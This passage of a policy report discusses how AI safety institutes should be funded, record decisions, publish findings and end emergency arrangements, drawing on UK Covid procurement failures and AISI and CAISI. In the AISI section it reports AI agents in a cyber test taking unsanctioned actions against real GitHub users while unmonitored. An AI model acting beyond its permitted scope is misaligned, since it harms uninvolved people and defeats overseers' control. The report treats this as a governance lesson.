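A legal right of access is the strongest safeguard. The EU's AI Act now lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a powerful model there. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and they could avoid the condition by staying out of the British market or launching there later. Such a law would not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

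Britain therefore also needs an agreement with the United States. It could let American agencies test a new model first for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, after which the developer could give it to AISI. This would address the White House's stated concern about securing American systems and leave AISI time to test before release, if developers planned for both periods.

Public money should pay for the body's staff, computing power and evaluations. If industry contributes to a research fund, an independent panel should choose the projects, and the funders should have no veto over research topics. Governments can check how dependent the body is by asking what would stop if a company withdrew. Without OpenAI's pledge, the Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its money, but AISI could go on testing OpenAI's models. If a company were paying the testers' salaries, its withdrawal would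 end the tests.

Several independent testers can catch a problem that one has missed or played down. For example, AISI and CAISSI could run their own tests on the same model and record their conclusions before comparing them. Having several testers offers less protection if they all need the same company's permission, as non-profit evaluators usually do. Universities can add some independence by repeating the tests on open-weight models, though these are some months behind the most advanced models.

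Published terms would let outsiders see whether access is deteriorating. The body can also log every change a company asks it to make to a draft report. Suppose a developer requests 50 changes in a year. The body accepts all 35 that correct mistakes or remove secrets. The other 15 only soften the wording. If the body accepts 12 of those 15, an outside reviewer should read the original drafts and interview the testers. If it accepts two, the company's influence on the text is probably small, although the log would not include criticisms the testers chose not to write.

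## Recording and publishing decisions

A written record takes less work than any other safeguard when a decision is made, because the decision-maker already knows everything that should go into it. Each note might take 20 minutes. At that rate, explaining all 374 of the health department's pandemic PPE contracts would have taken one person about 125 hours, or roughly three weeks of work.

A record is also the hardest safeguard to add later. People forget, change jobs and replace their phones, and once a decision attracts criticism, anything they write about it looks like a defence. Even simple facts become hard to recover. In November 2020 the National Audit Office counted 47 suppliers that won contracts through the High Priority Lane, but by 2026 the official count was 54.

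Records matter more when a department buys without competition. A direct award produces no competing bids or scores to show why the supplier was chosen, so the official's own explanation may be the only evidence.

### The Randox contracts

Randox Laboratories, a Northern Irish company, sold Covid-19 testing services to the government. Public bodies awarded Randox and its partner Qnostics 22 contracts worth up to £776.9 million between January 2020 and December 2021, according to the National Audit Office. They awarded about 60% of that value without competition. The health department signed the first testing contract, for £132.4 million, on 30 March 2020.

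The department gave the auditors no papers on the detailed negotiations for that contract or on possible conflicts of interest. Officials kept minutes of only two of the eight meetings about testing that ministers and Randox took part in during 2020 and 2021. The department also failed to disclose that Randox had attended four ministerial meetings. These gaps were especially awkward because an MP, Owen Paterson, was a paid consultant to Randox.

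The auditors saw no evidence that the department had awarded the contracts improperly, but they could not give their normal assurance that it had acted properly. This leaves an honest official under a doubt that a few pages of notes might have removed.

Urgency explains the missing papers in March better than it explains the department's decision in October to add £328.3 million to the original contract instead of holding a competition. That contract was due to end in June. If the file had included a review date, somebody might have asked in early summer whether there was now time for a competition.

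### What to write down

The table lists six things to record for each urgent decision, with an example from 2020 of why each one matters.

| Entry | What to write | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | The alternatives, including waiting, and why officials rejected them | A High Court judge found that nobody had considered another company before hiring Public First |
| Reason for urgency | When the need arose, when delay would start to do harm and how long a competition would take | Several of the 20 contracts that auditors examined had no proper explanation |
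| Who decided | The decider, anyone who recommended the supplier and anyone who objected | Most of the Randox meetings with ministers had no minutes |
| Interests declared | Each person's relevant interests, or "none", and who stepped out | The department had no papers on conflicts for Randox's first testing contract |
| Price check | The comparison officials made, or a statement that they made none | A PPE buyer admitted that nobody had checked for excessive profits |
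| Date for review | When the decision lapses unless somebody renews it | A 12-week Randox contract grew by £328.3 million |

On an internal form in April 2020, the PPE buyer had to explain how officials would stop suppliers from making excessive profits. The answer, quoted by Hallett, was that "no analysis has been conducted as to whether domestic firms are profiteering", because the shortage mattered more. This makes the officials look bad, but it is a good record because an auditor can see which check they skipped and why.

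Suppose an AI safety body needs a firm to start investigating a runaway AI agent within two days. In a note on its decision, the body could record that the deputy director called three firms. One had no security-cleared staff, and another could not start for ten days. The body chose the third, which charged £1,400 a day, compared with £1,250 and £1,500 at the others. The head of research, who used to work for the chosen firm, took no part in the decision, and the contract ends after 30 days unless the director renews it.

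Officials can use the same entries to record decisions that involve no purchase, such as which model to test first or whether to delay publishing a finding. If nobody wrote a note at the time, officials should write one later and give the date they wrote it, because a backdated note is worse than none.

### Late publication and the High Court

Auditors can ask for a department's files, but everyone else depends on what it publishes. In 2020, departments had to publish a legal notice within 30 days of awarding a large contract. Official guidance also recommended publishing basic details of all contracts within 90 days.

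Departments often missed both deadlines. The National Audit Office looked at 1,664 contracts worth more than £25,000 awarded by the end of July. Departments had published the details of only 25% within 90 days, and 55%, or about 915, were still unpublished on 10 November. The average delay was 92 days, but that counts only the published contracts, so the final average must have been longer.

The health department missed the 30-day publication deadline for 504 of the 535 PPE contracts (94%) it awarded directly up to 7 October 2020, according to Hallett. Scotland's main health buyer missed it for 59 of 74 contracts, but Northern Ireland's missed it for only seven of 48. Both had far fewer contracts than the department, so volume alone does not explain the delays. Some published information was also misleading. For its largest PPE contract, the Welsh buying body named a Welsh broker but not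 the Chinese supplier, because it believed the rules did not require it to name the supplier.

In its *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report*, the UK government regretted the late publication but said that officials had put their time into securing PPE. It also said the auditors had analysed just 20 of 8,600 contracts. The auditors did limit their detailed case studies to 20, but their publication figures covered 1,664 contracts.

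This is a good defence for April 2020, when protecting nurses mattered more than uploading notices, but it soon weakens. If each of the 535 notices had taken a full day, ten of the PPE team's 508 officials could have finished them in about 11 weeks. But the work was slow. Officials had to search several outdated systems, and they checked each notice by hand, partly because they feared a mistake would bring criticism or a lawsuit.

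The Good Law Project and three MPs took the health secretary, Matt Hancock, to court over the late publication of Covid contract notices. In February 2021 a High Court judge, Chamberlain (2021), ruled in *Good Law Project v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* that Hancock had acted unlawfully. The department had taken 47 days on average to publish these notices, compared with 29 for other contracts, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Kicking the 'can' falls foul of UK procurement law* (2021). Hancock's lawyers did not argue that the workload or the emergency excused the breach, although the government had publicly blamed the workload the previous November.

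The judge, Chamberlain, said the public were "entitled to see who this money was going to", according to Irish Legal News' *UK: Hancock acted unlawfully by failing to publish details of Covid-19 contracts*. Prompt notices would have let people raise concerns with auditors or through MPs. He also noted that the case had prompted the government to admit the breach, late in the proceedings. 11KBW, a barristers' chambers, highlighted his view that the duty to publish "serves a vital public function", particularly without an advertised competition.

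Neither Chamberlain nor Hallett found a deliberate policy of neglecting publication. Hallett accepted that delays may have been understandable at first, but thought they became less so as the pandemic went on. Hancock had told the Inquiry that the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later". Hallett thought earlier publication would have reduced suspicion of ministers and officials, some of which may have been unfounded. In a few cases, campaigners had to make freedom of information requests or threaten legal action before departments published contract information or acknowledged the problem.

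### The Pfizer messages

Officials can also conduct part of a fast negotiation by text message. In early 2021 it emerged that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged texts with Pfizer chief executive Albert Bourla during negotiations to buy vaccines. Matina Stevi, a New York Times journalist, asked the Commission for all their messages between 1 January 2021 and 11 May 2022. The Commission replied that it did not hold them.

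The EU's General Court annulled that refusal on 14 May 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Access to documents* (2025). The judges said the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. It had not made clear whether someone had deleted them or whether the president had changed phones. The ruling did not establish what the messages contained and could not recover them if they no longer existed.

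Access Info (2025), a group that campaigns for freedom of information, attributed the gap to an internal rule that requires Commission officials to register only documents containing important information that is "not short-lived". Nobody had registered the texts. The Commission treats text messages as "ephemeral", according to *European court rules for New York Times over texts* (McNeil, 2025). Such a rule is weak because the people who send a message may also decide whether it is important enough to keep.

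Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began with a WhatsApp message, and a witness could still give the Covid-19 Inquiry its date and contents four years later. The chair of an AI safety body will probably get texts from company founders, some of them old friends. The chair should forward any message about access, money or test results to an official mailbox the same day, and nobody should set work messages to disappear.

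### What British law now requires

The Procurement Act 2023 requires a notice of reasons before a direct award. It also normally requires a department to announce the award before signing and to publish the details within 30 days of signing. In 2020, departments had to publish a notice only afterwards. For contracts worth more than £5 million, a department must usually publish the contract itself within 90 days. A new Procurement Review Unit can investigate alleged breaches and make recommendations.

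The Act also requires departments to use a central digital platform. Hallett called this promising but doubted that it would fix the delays alone. Scotland, which has separate rules, had required a single platform for years and still published its notices late. She recommended that any such platform collect the information automatically and reduce the work for officials. An AI body can start by making its decision note a form with separate boxes for the supplier, price, date and reasons, so that software can turn most of it into the public notice.

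Departments must also keep records that explain their main decisions on a contract, but normally for only three years after signing it. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard its evidence on PPE about five years after the first purchases. A new AI body should keep its founding records for at least ten years.

### Does secrecy reduce trust?

Hallett concluded that late publication had helped to undermine public confidence, but gave no survey figures. There seems to be no good measurement of how late contract notices alone affect trust.

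The nearest British evidence concerns a different kind of special treatment. On 22 May 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, had travelled from London to Durham during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people, collected between 24 April and 11 June. In England, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell sharply in the days after the story broke, while people in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own governments, showed no such large fall. The timing and the comparison make the story a likely cause. However, the respondents were not a random sample, and a broken lockdown rule probably angers people more than a notice published late does.

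Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effects of openness in 2021 in an experiment with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust. An AI safety body that reports a model's faults plainly might similarly make people warier of the model and more confident in the body.

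In 2013 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reported experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which greater transparency did little for trust in government and sometimes reduced it. People may dislike what they learn. An AI body therefore can't count on becoming more popular by publishing, but outsiders need its reports to check whether it deserves their trust.

### What an AI safety body can publish

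Procurement law covers only part of an AI body's work. Developers usually provide their models free, so no contract notice will show which models the body received or on what terms. The body has to decide for itself how much of this information to publish.

A safety body can be most open about its methods. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Britain planned to publish best practice for model evaluation that July. Other countries had become interested after AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. But a developer could train its next model on published test questions, which would make the scores unreliable. The body can publish the scoring rules, the number of runs and a few sample questions, and keep the remaining questions secret.

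An AI safety body has to delay publishing some results. If a test reveals an unfixed flaw in widely used software, an early report could help criminals exploit it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon may never be safe to release. Even then, the body can usually say that it ran the test and how serious the result was, and show the full report to a few security-cleared members of parliament.

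Companies also have fair reasons to want some information kept confidential. If the body disclosed what an unreleased model could do, rivals would benefit and the developer might refuse to share its next one. But most commercial secrets lose their value with time, and a launch date is no longer secret after the launch. The body could therefore set an expiry date whenever it agrees to keep something confidential. The company could ask for an extension but would have to give a reason.

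Each report should also state the terms of access, including how many days the testers had the model, so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result.

### AISI and CAISSI

AISI was unusually frank about an incident it discovered on 28 July 2026, in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. It published its report on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. It had first told GitHub, the software platform where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted.

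The AI Security Institute (AISI) named the models responsible. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two, so the report was awkward for two companies whose cooperation AISI needs. AISI also admitted that it had no system designed to watch the agents during the test, that some badly configured prompts made the task look impossible, and that it had not reconsidered the risks quickly enough as models improved.

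On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament about the summer's incidents at the AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, which was a criticism of the government's own institute. On 1 October, 65 days after the discovery, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), in which it described the changes it had made and said that most testing could resume.

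Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought AISI was right to disclose the incident, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But AISI declined the magazine's interview requests, so the reporter could not question the people who ran the test. AISI said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR, which would help.

MPs also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. On the day of Narayan's statement, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested in July, almost two months earlier.

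In November, AISI's advice to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, became public within a day. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times, they also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

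Governments rarely publish officials' advice so quickly. The letter allowed the public to compare Burnham's warnings with what the scientists had told him, but it also supported his call that day for an international agreement on AI. A harder test will come when AISI wants to publish something that a prime minister would rather keep quiet, since it has no statutory right to publish against a minister's wishes.

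CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. In late 2024, CAISI and AISI had published joint results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies continued to share models with the two governments.

The halt may have an innocent explanation, since CAISI still has no permanent director, has lost staff and has about an eighth of AISI's budget. Official secrecy is a less convincing reason, because CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified tests. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no proof that anyone has done so, but without reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI suppressed a finding, found no problems or never ran the test.

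The US car safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data. CAISI could not copy this completely, because a detailed report on an AI model's weaknesses might help an attacker. But it could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the dates and a reason for withholding each result. Even a small staff could produce that list in an afternoon, and it would give Congress at least part of the answer it asked for in August.

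## Ending the emergency arrangements

People can learn from a published decision that officials took a shortcut, but the shortcut continues until somebody ends it. The staff who use a faster procedure usually want to keep it. Those who would benefit from ending it, such as a supplier that never had a chance to bid, may not know it exists.

### Why temporary arrangements last

In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for 26 years, until a permanent law took over. The threat continued for much of that time, so MPs were not necessarily careless to extend the powers, but anyone who voted against renewal also risked blame for the next attack.

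An arrangement inside a department can last even more easily, because nobody has to vote on it. Ending a direct award means running a tender, which the current supplier might lose. Ending a special approval panel means going back to a slower queue. Either change slows the unit down immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

The emergency in AI safety also has no obvious end. In September 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year. A body that plans to return to normal rules once things calm down could wait a very long time. If it will always need to hire quickly, it should ask for a permanent fast procedure with its own checks, as AISI did with its class approvals.

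### Devices that end them

The most important question about any device for ending emergency arrangements is what happens if everybody forgets about it. An arrangement with an expiry date ends anyway, while one with only a review date continues.

Under the Coronavirus Act 2020, the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers, most of which were due to expire after two years. In September 2020 MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate, in which they could only keep or reject the whole package. The expiry date was more effective. Most of the remaining powers lapsed in March 2022, because ministers would have had to act to extend them.

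After the Covid-19 Inquiry reported on procurement, Spotlight on Corruption published a call from anti-corruption campaigners for an emergency buying plan with clear limits, review points and sunset clauses, which are legal terms that end a power on a set date. An AI safety body could use five devices to end its emergency arrangements.

| Device | What it ends | When to set it in motion | How it can fail |
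|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A raised spending limit or a special approval panel | On the day the limit rises | Renewal becomes routine |
| Review point | A shortcut that might deserve to become permanent | On a fixed date, with a reviewer from outside the unit | Nobody acts on the review |
| New tender | A contract first awarded directly | About four months before the contract ends | The current supplier knows too much more than its rivals |
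| Open competition | A post first filled directly | When the interim leader arrives | Good candidates assume that the interim leader will win |
| Act of Parliament | Reliance on ministers' and companies' goodwill | While the body is still popular | The law arrives late or fixes outdated duties |

A new tender needs the earliest start. An ordinary one takes roughly 79 days, so a department whose contract ends on 1 December has to begin by 13 September. If the new supplier needs a month to take over, the department has to begin by mid-August. The first contract should also require the supplier to hand over its test methods and results, because otherwise rivals would have to bid for work that only the first supplier has seen.

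Expiry dates can cause damage if they all fall together. A body that hires 30 researchers on two-year contracts in the summer before a summit could lose all of them within a few weeks two years later. Giving ten of them 18 months, ten 24 months and ten 30 months would limit the loss at any one time to a third of the team, and each recruitment competition would be smaller.

Each renewal should also be harder to get than the last. The accounting officer might approve the first extension of a higher spending limit and the Treasury the second, with each publishing the reason. After that, the department would have to make the limit part of its ordinary rules or give it up.

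### How the Vaccine Taskforce ended

The Vaccine Taskforce closed in September 2022, about two and a half years after it began. Its funding had already returned to ordinary control. The Treasury paid for the 2020 programme from its reserve, which it keeps for unforeseen needs, but in 2021 an ordinary spending review set vaccine budgets up to 2025.

According to the UK government's review, the work moved in stages. In August 2021 the taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments, and the health department took responsibility for vaccine supply. In October 2022 the UK Health Security Agency took over supply as a permanent function, while the Office for Life Sciences took over the programme to build up vaccine manufacturing in Britain. The buyers therefore worked under the health department for 14 months before their unit closed.

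The review judged that the taskforce succeeded at its main job. By mid-November 2020 it had agreed outline terms for all seven vaccines in its portfolio. The taskforce had estimated that each had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective, but the regulator had approved all seven by the end of 2022. The review credits the taskforce's mix of outside experts and civil servants, its close work with suppliers, and the ministerial panel that approved deals.

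The government's review is weaker evidence about what was lost when the taskforce closed. The government was reviewing its own unit, and it considered the taskforce's third aim, long-term manufacturing capacity, only where that had helped the original pandemic response. The investments with the longest-term purpose therefore got the least attention.

Some of those investments were later sold, repurposed or cancelled. The government put £141 million into the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, including £48 million as late as March 2021. The centre's board decided in April 2022 to sell it to Catalent, a multinational company. The taskforce also spent £127.3 million on a centre in Essex that was never needed for Covid-19 vaccines and turned to cell and gene therapies. It cancelled its order with Valneva, a vaccine maker, in September 2021, seven months before the regulator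 approved the vaccine.

The government had reasonable grounds for these changes. Other factories had met the demand, Catalent planned to invest about £120 million in the Oxfordshire site, Moderna agreed to build a vaccine centre in Britain, and an idle factory is expensive to keep. But the Oxfordshire centre was partly insurance against the next pandemic, and it could still have been useful for that even though this one ended without it. Bingham told MPs in late 2022 that she was unhappy with how the government was treating pandemic preparation.

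Losing staff is harder to measure than losing buildings. Many of the taskforce's outside recruits had employers to return to, and the review does not record how many people moved to the successor bodies. Six months before a closure or merger, an AI safety body could avoid this gap by listing who knows how to do each important task and who will do it afterwards.

### AISI's changes without a law

AISI, by contrast, began as a temporary taskforce in 2023 and grew into an institute, and nobody set a date for reconsidering it. This was mostly sensible, because the need for testing increased. But ministers have changed its name, emphasis and place in government by announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

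The biggest change of emphasis came in February 2025, when the technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters could say that a small team had to choose, while opponents could argue that people harmed by biased systems had lost an advocate inside government. MPs did not get to decide on the change. There was some continuity, as the institute went on to publish a large study of how AI models persuade people.

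In July 2026 ministers announced another move, which would transfer responsibility for AISI from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines 10 Downing Street with core parts of the Cabinet Office. On 30 November the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the Prime Minister still placed the institute in the science department. The page's footer may just be out of date, but the discrepancy matters a little because such a move normally changes which accounting officer is responsible for the money, and the public ought to know who that is.

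The autumn's announcements gave AISI more to do. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government, and helping the National Cyber Security Centre plan for incidents involving AI agents. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Budget had provided £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give AISI's share.

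### The AI Taskforce and the missing statute

The UK government's AI Taskforce is a different body, although some of the same people work for both. The government announced it on 24 July 2026, before the autumn measures. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread the use of AI in public services and promote growth, and it does not test models for danger.

The taskforce's lines of responsibility are fairly clear. It reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, much as Bingham did. On 30 November the Prime Minister also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The July announcement set no end date or countable target for the taskforce, so there is no agreed point for reviewing whether it should continue.

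The two bodies now share an office and several people. Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, runs the taskforce, and Jade Leung became both vice chair of AISI and the taskforce's security adviser in September. This could help AISI, because a worrying test result can reach the Prime Minister quickly. It could also put pressure on the testers, since the office responsible for them wants more AI in hospitals and schools. There is no evidence that this has happened. Ministers could reduce the risk by promising in writing that nobody in the taskforce can change or delay an AISI report.

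The government announced no plans that autumn to give AISI a basis in law. Narayan said in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary", which leaves ministers to decide what is necessary. The main bill on the government's list, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, strengthens security rules for essential services and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are also considering how the wider regime might cover AI incidents and near misses. That could give some regulators useful information, but it would not give AISI a right to see a model.

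Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that even widening AISI's job to support Britain's AI-testing industry would take a deliberate political decision. For now ministers can make such a decision alone, and a later minister can reverse it just as easily. A short Act could set the institute's purpose, its right to publish and how ministers appoint or dismiss its director. The Act could leave the list of risks to the institute, since the list would need to change often. Parliament could pass it without first settling every argument about regulating AI companies.

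### What American law would fix

American officials renamed their testing centre twice in two years without asking Congress. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills that would make such changes harder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

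| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Government can block models it considers unacceptably dangerous |
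| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to secure access. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. The other two bills rely on outside organisations, whose independence would depend on who chose and paid them. If developers did both, the bills would repeat a weakness of the September accord between President Trump and the AI companies.

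The comparison is less reassuring about the regulator's independence, because it mentions no rule on who would choose the head or on what grounds the head could be dismissed. Since the regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, the commerce secretary would probably supervise its head unless the law said otherwise. If the statute defined the regulator's powers but not the terms of its leadership, an administration could still dismiss a director within days, as the current administration did in April 2026.

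Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Part of the delay allows for due process, because American agencies must normally publish proposed rules and consider comments before enforcing them. The delay also has a political drawback, because it could leave the next president to enforce most of the act. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If a new version became law on 1 July 2027, its main measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office.

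Passing any of them will be difficult. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives. Two Republicans led the original FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, and Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who led the original, is not formally a sponsor. In December, only the SAFE AI draft had support from both parties, and only one Republican supported it.

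The executive branch can act much faster. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, 93 days after the companies signed the accord. The White House could drop the demand in January.

In Europe, by contrast, a new government in one country cannot withdraw the powers to evaluate AI models and fine their makers. Those powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can only amend together. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision and could reorganise or rename it. But when it wanted to postpone parts of the Act on high-risk systems in November 2025, it had to ask the Parliament and the governments to agree.

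That protection took more than five years to build. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and gained its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A country that waited that long to begin testing would have missed several generations of models. If it starts with an interim body, ministers should introduce the bill while the first year's urgency still gives it support.

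### Preparing before the next emergency

Emergency arrangements are easier to end when officials design them before the emergency. Hallett's inquiry blamed the High Priority Lane on a lack of readiness and found that the buying plans in place in 2020 had never gone through a realistic test. Hallett thought more trained buyers and better technology could have made the lane unnecessary.

Besides agreeing spending approvals in advance, her main remedy is a pool of officials in each of the four nations trained in emergency buying. Dunton (2026), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that at least 20% of staff in each central health buying body would have to complete the training and take an annual refresher course. The governments would have 12 months to create emergency buying systems and three years to connect their data. *Procurement in a Nutshell*, a summary by the law firm Ward Hadaway, adds framework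 agreements set up in advance, with specialist suppliers and advisers already approved.

In July 2026 a government spokesperson said that ministers would consider the recommendations and respond "in due course". Hallett asks for replies within six months, by 14 January 2027. Her earlier report on political decision-making came out on 20 November 2025, and the UK government answered each of its 19 recommendations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026), a minister told Parliament about that reply 125 days after the report and said that a dashboard would track progress. A dashboard can record that a department finished its training course, but testing whether the staff could then buy anything quickly requires an exercise.

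An AI safety body could make the same preparation cheaply by keeping a reserve of 20 outside specialists, such as virologists and security researchers, who already have clearance and have declared their interests. If each spent seven days a year on training and exercises at £1,000 a day, this would cost £140,000, or 0.14% of the British taskforce's first £100 million. The body would need to recheck their declarations every year, because specialists change jobs and buy shares.

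The body needs a spending rule that officials can activate in an emergency. The Treasury could agree to raise the body's limit from, say, £5 million to £20 million for 90 days when a minister certifies a serious AI incident. The limit would fall back automatically unless the accounting officer published a case for one extension of the higher limit. The certificate would have to name an incident, so a minister could not use the rule for a summit.

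If officials draw up a list of approved suppliers once and then close it, the companies they happened to know that year get a permanent advantage. British procurement law already allows a better kind of list, the dynamic market, which qualified suppliers can apply to join at any time. The safety body would still have to run a competition among the suppliers on the list, but it could check their finances, security and ties to AI developers before an incident.

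The body should rehearse its emergency arrangements once a year. Officials could receive an invented report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital network, then have two days to find an evaluator, approve the money, record any conflicts of interest and draft the public notice. The exercise should end with the team closing the arrangements down and setting a date for replacing the emergency contract with an openly competed one.
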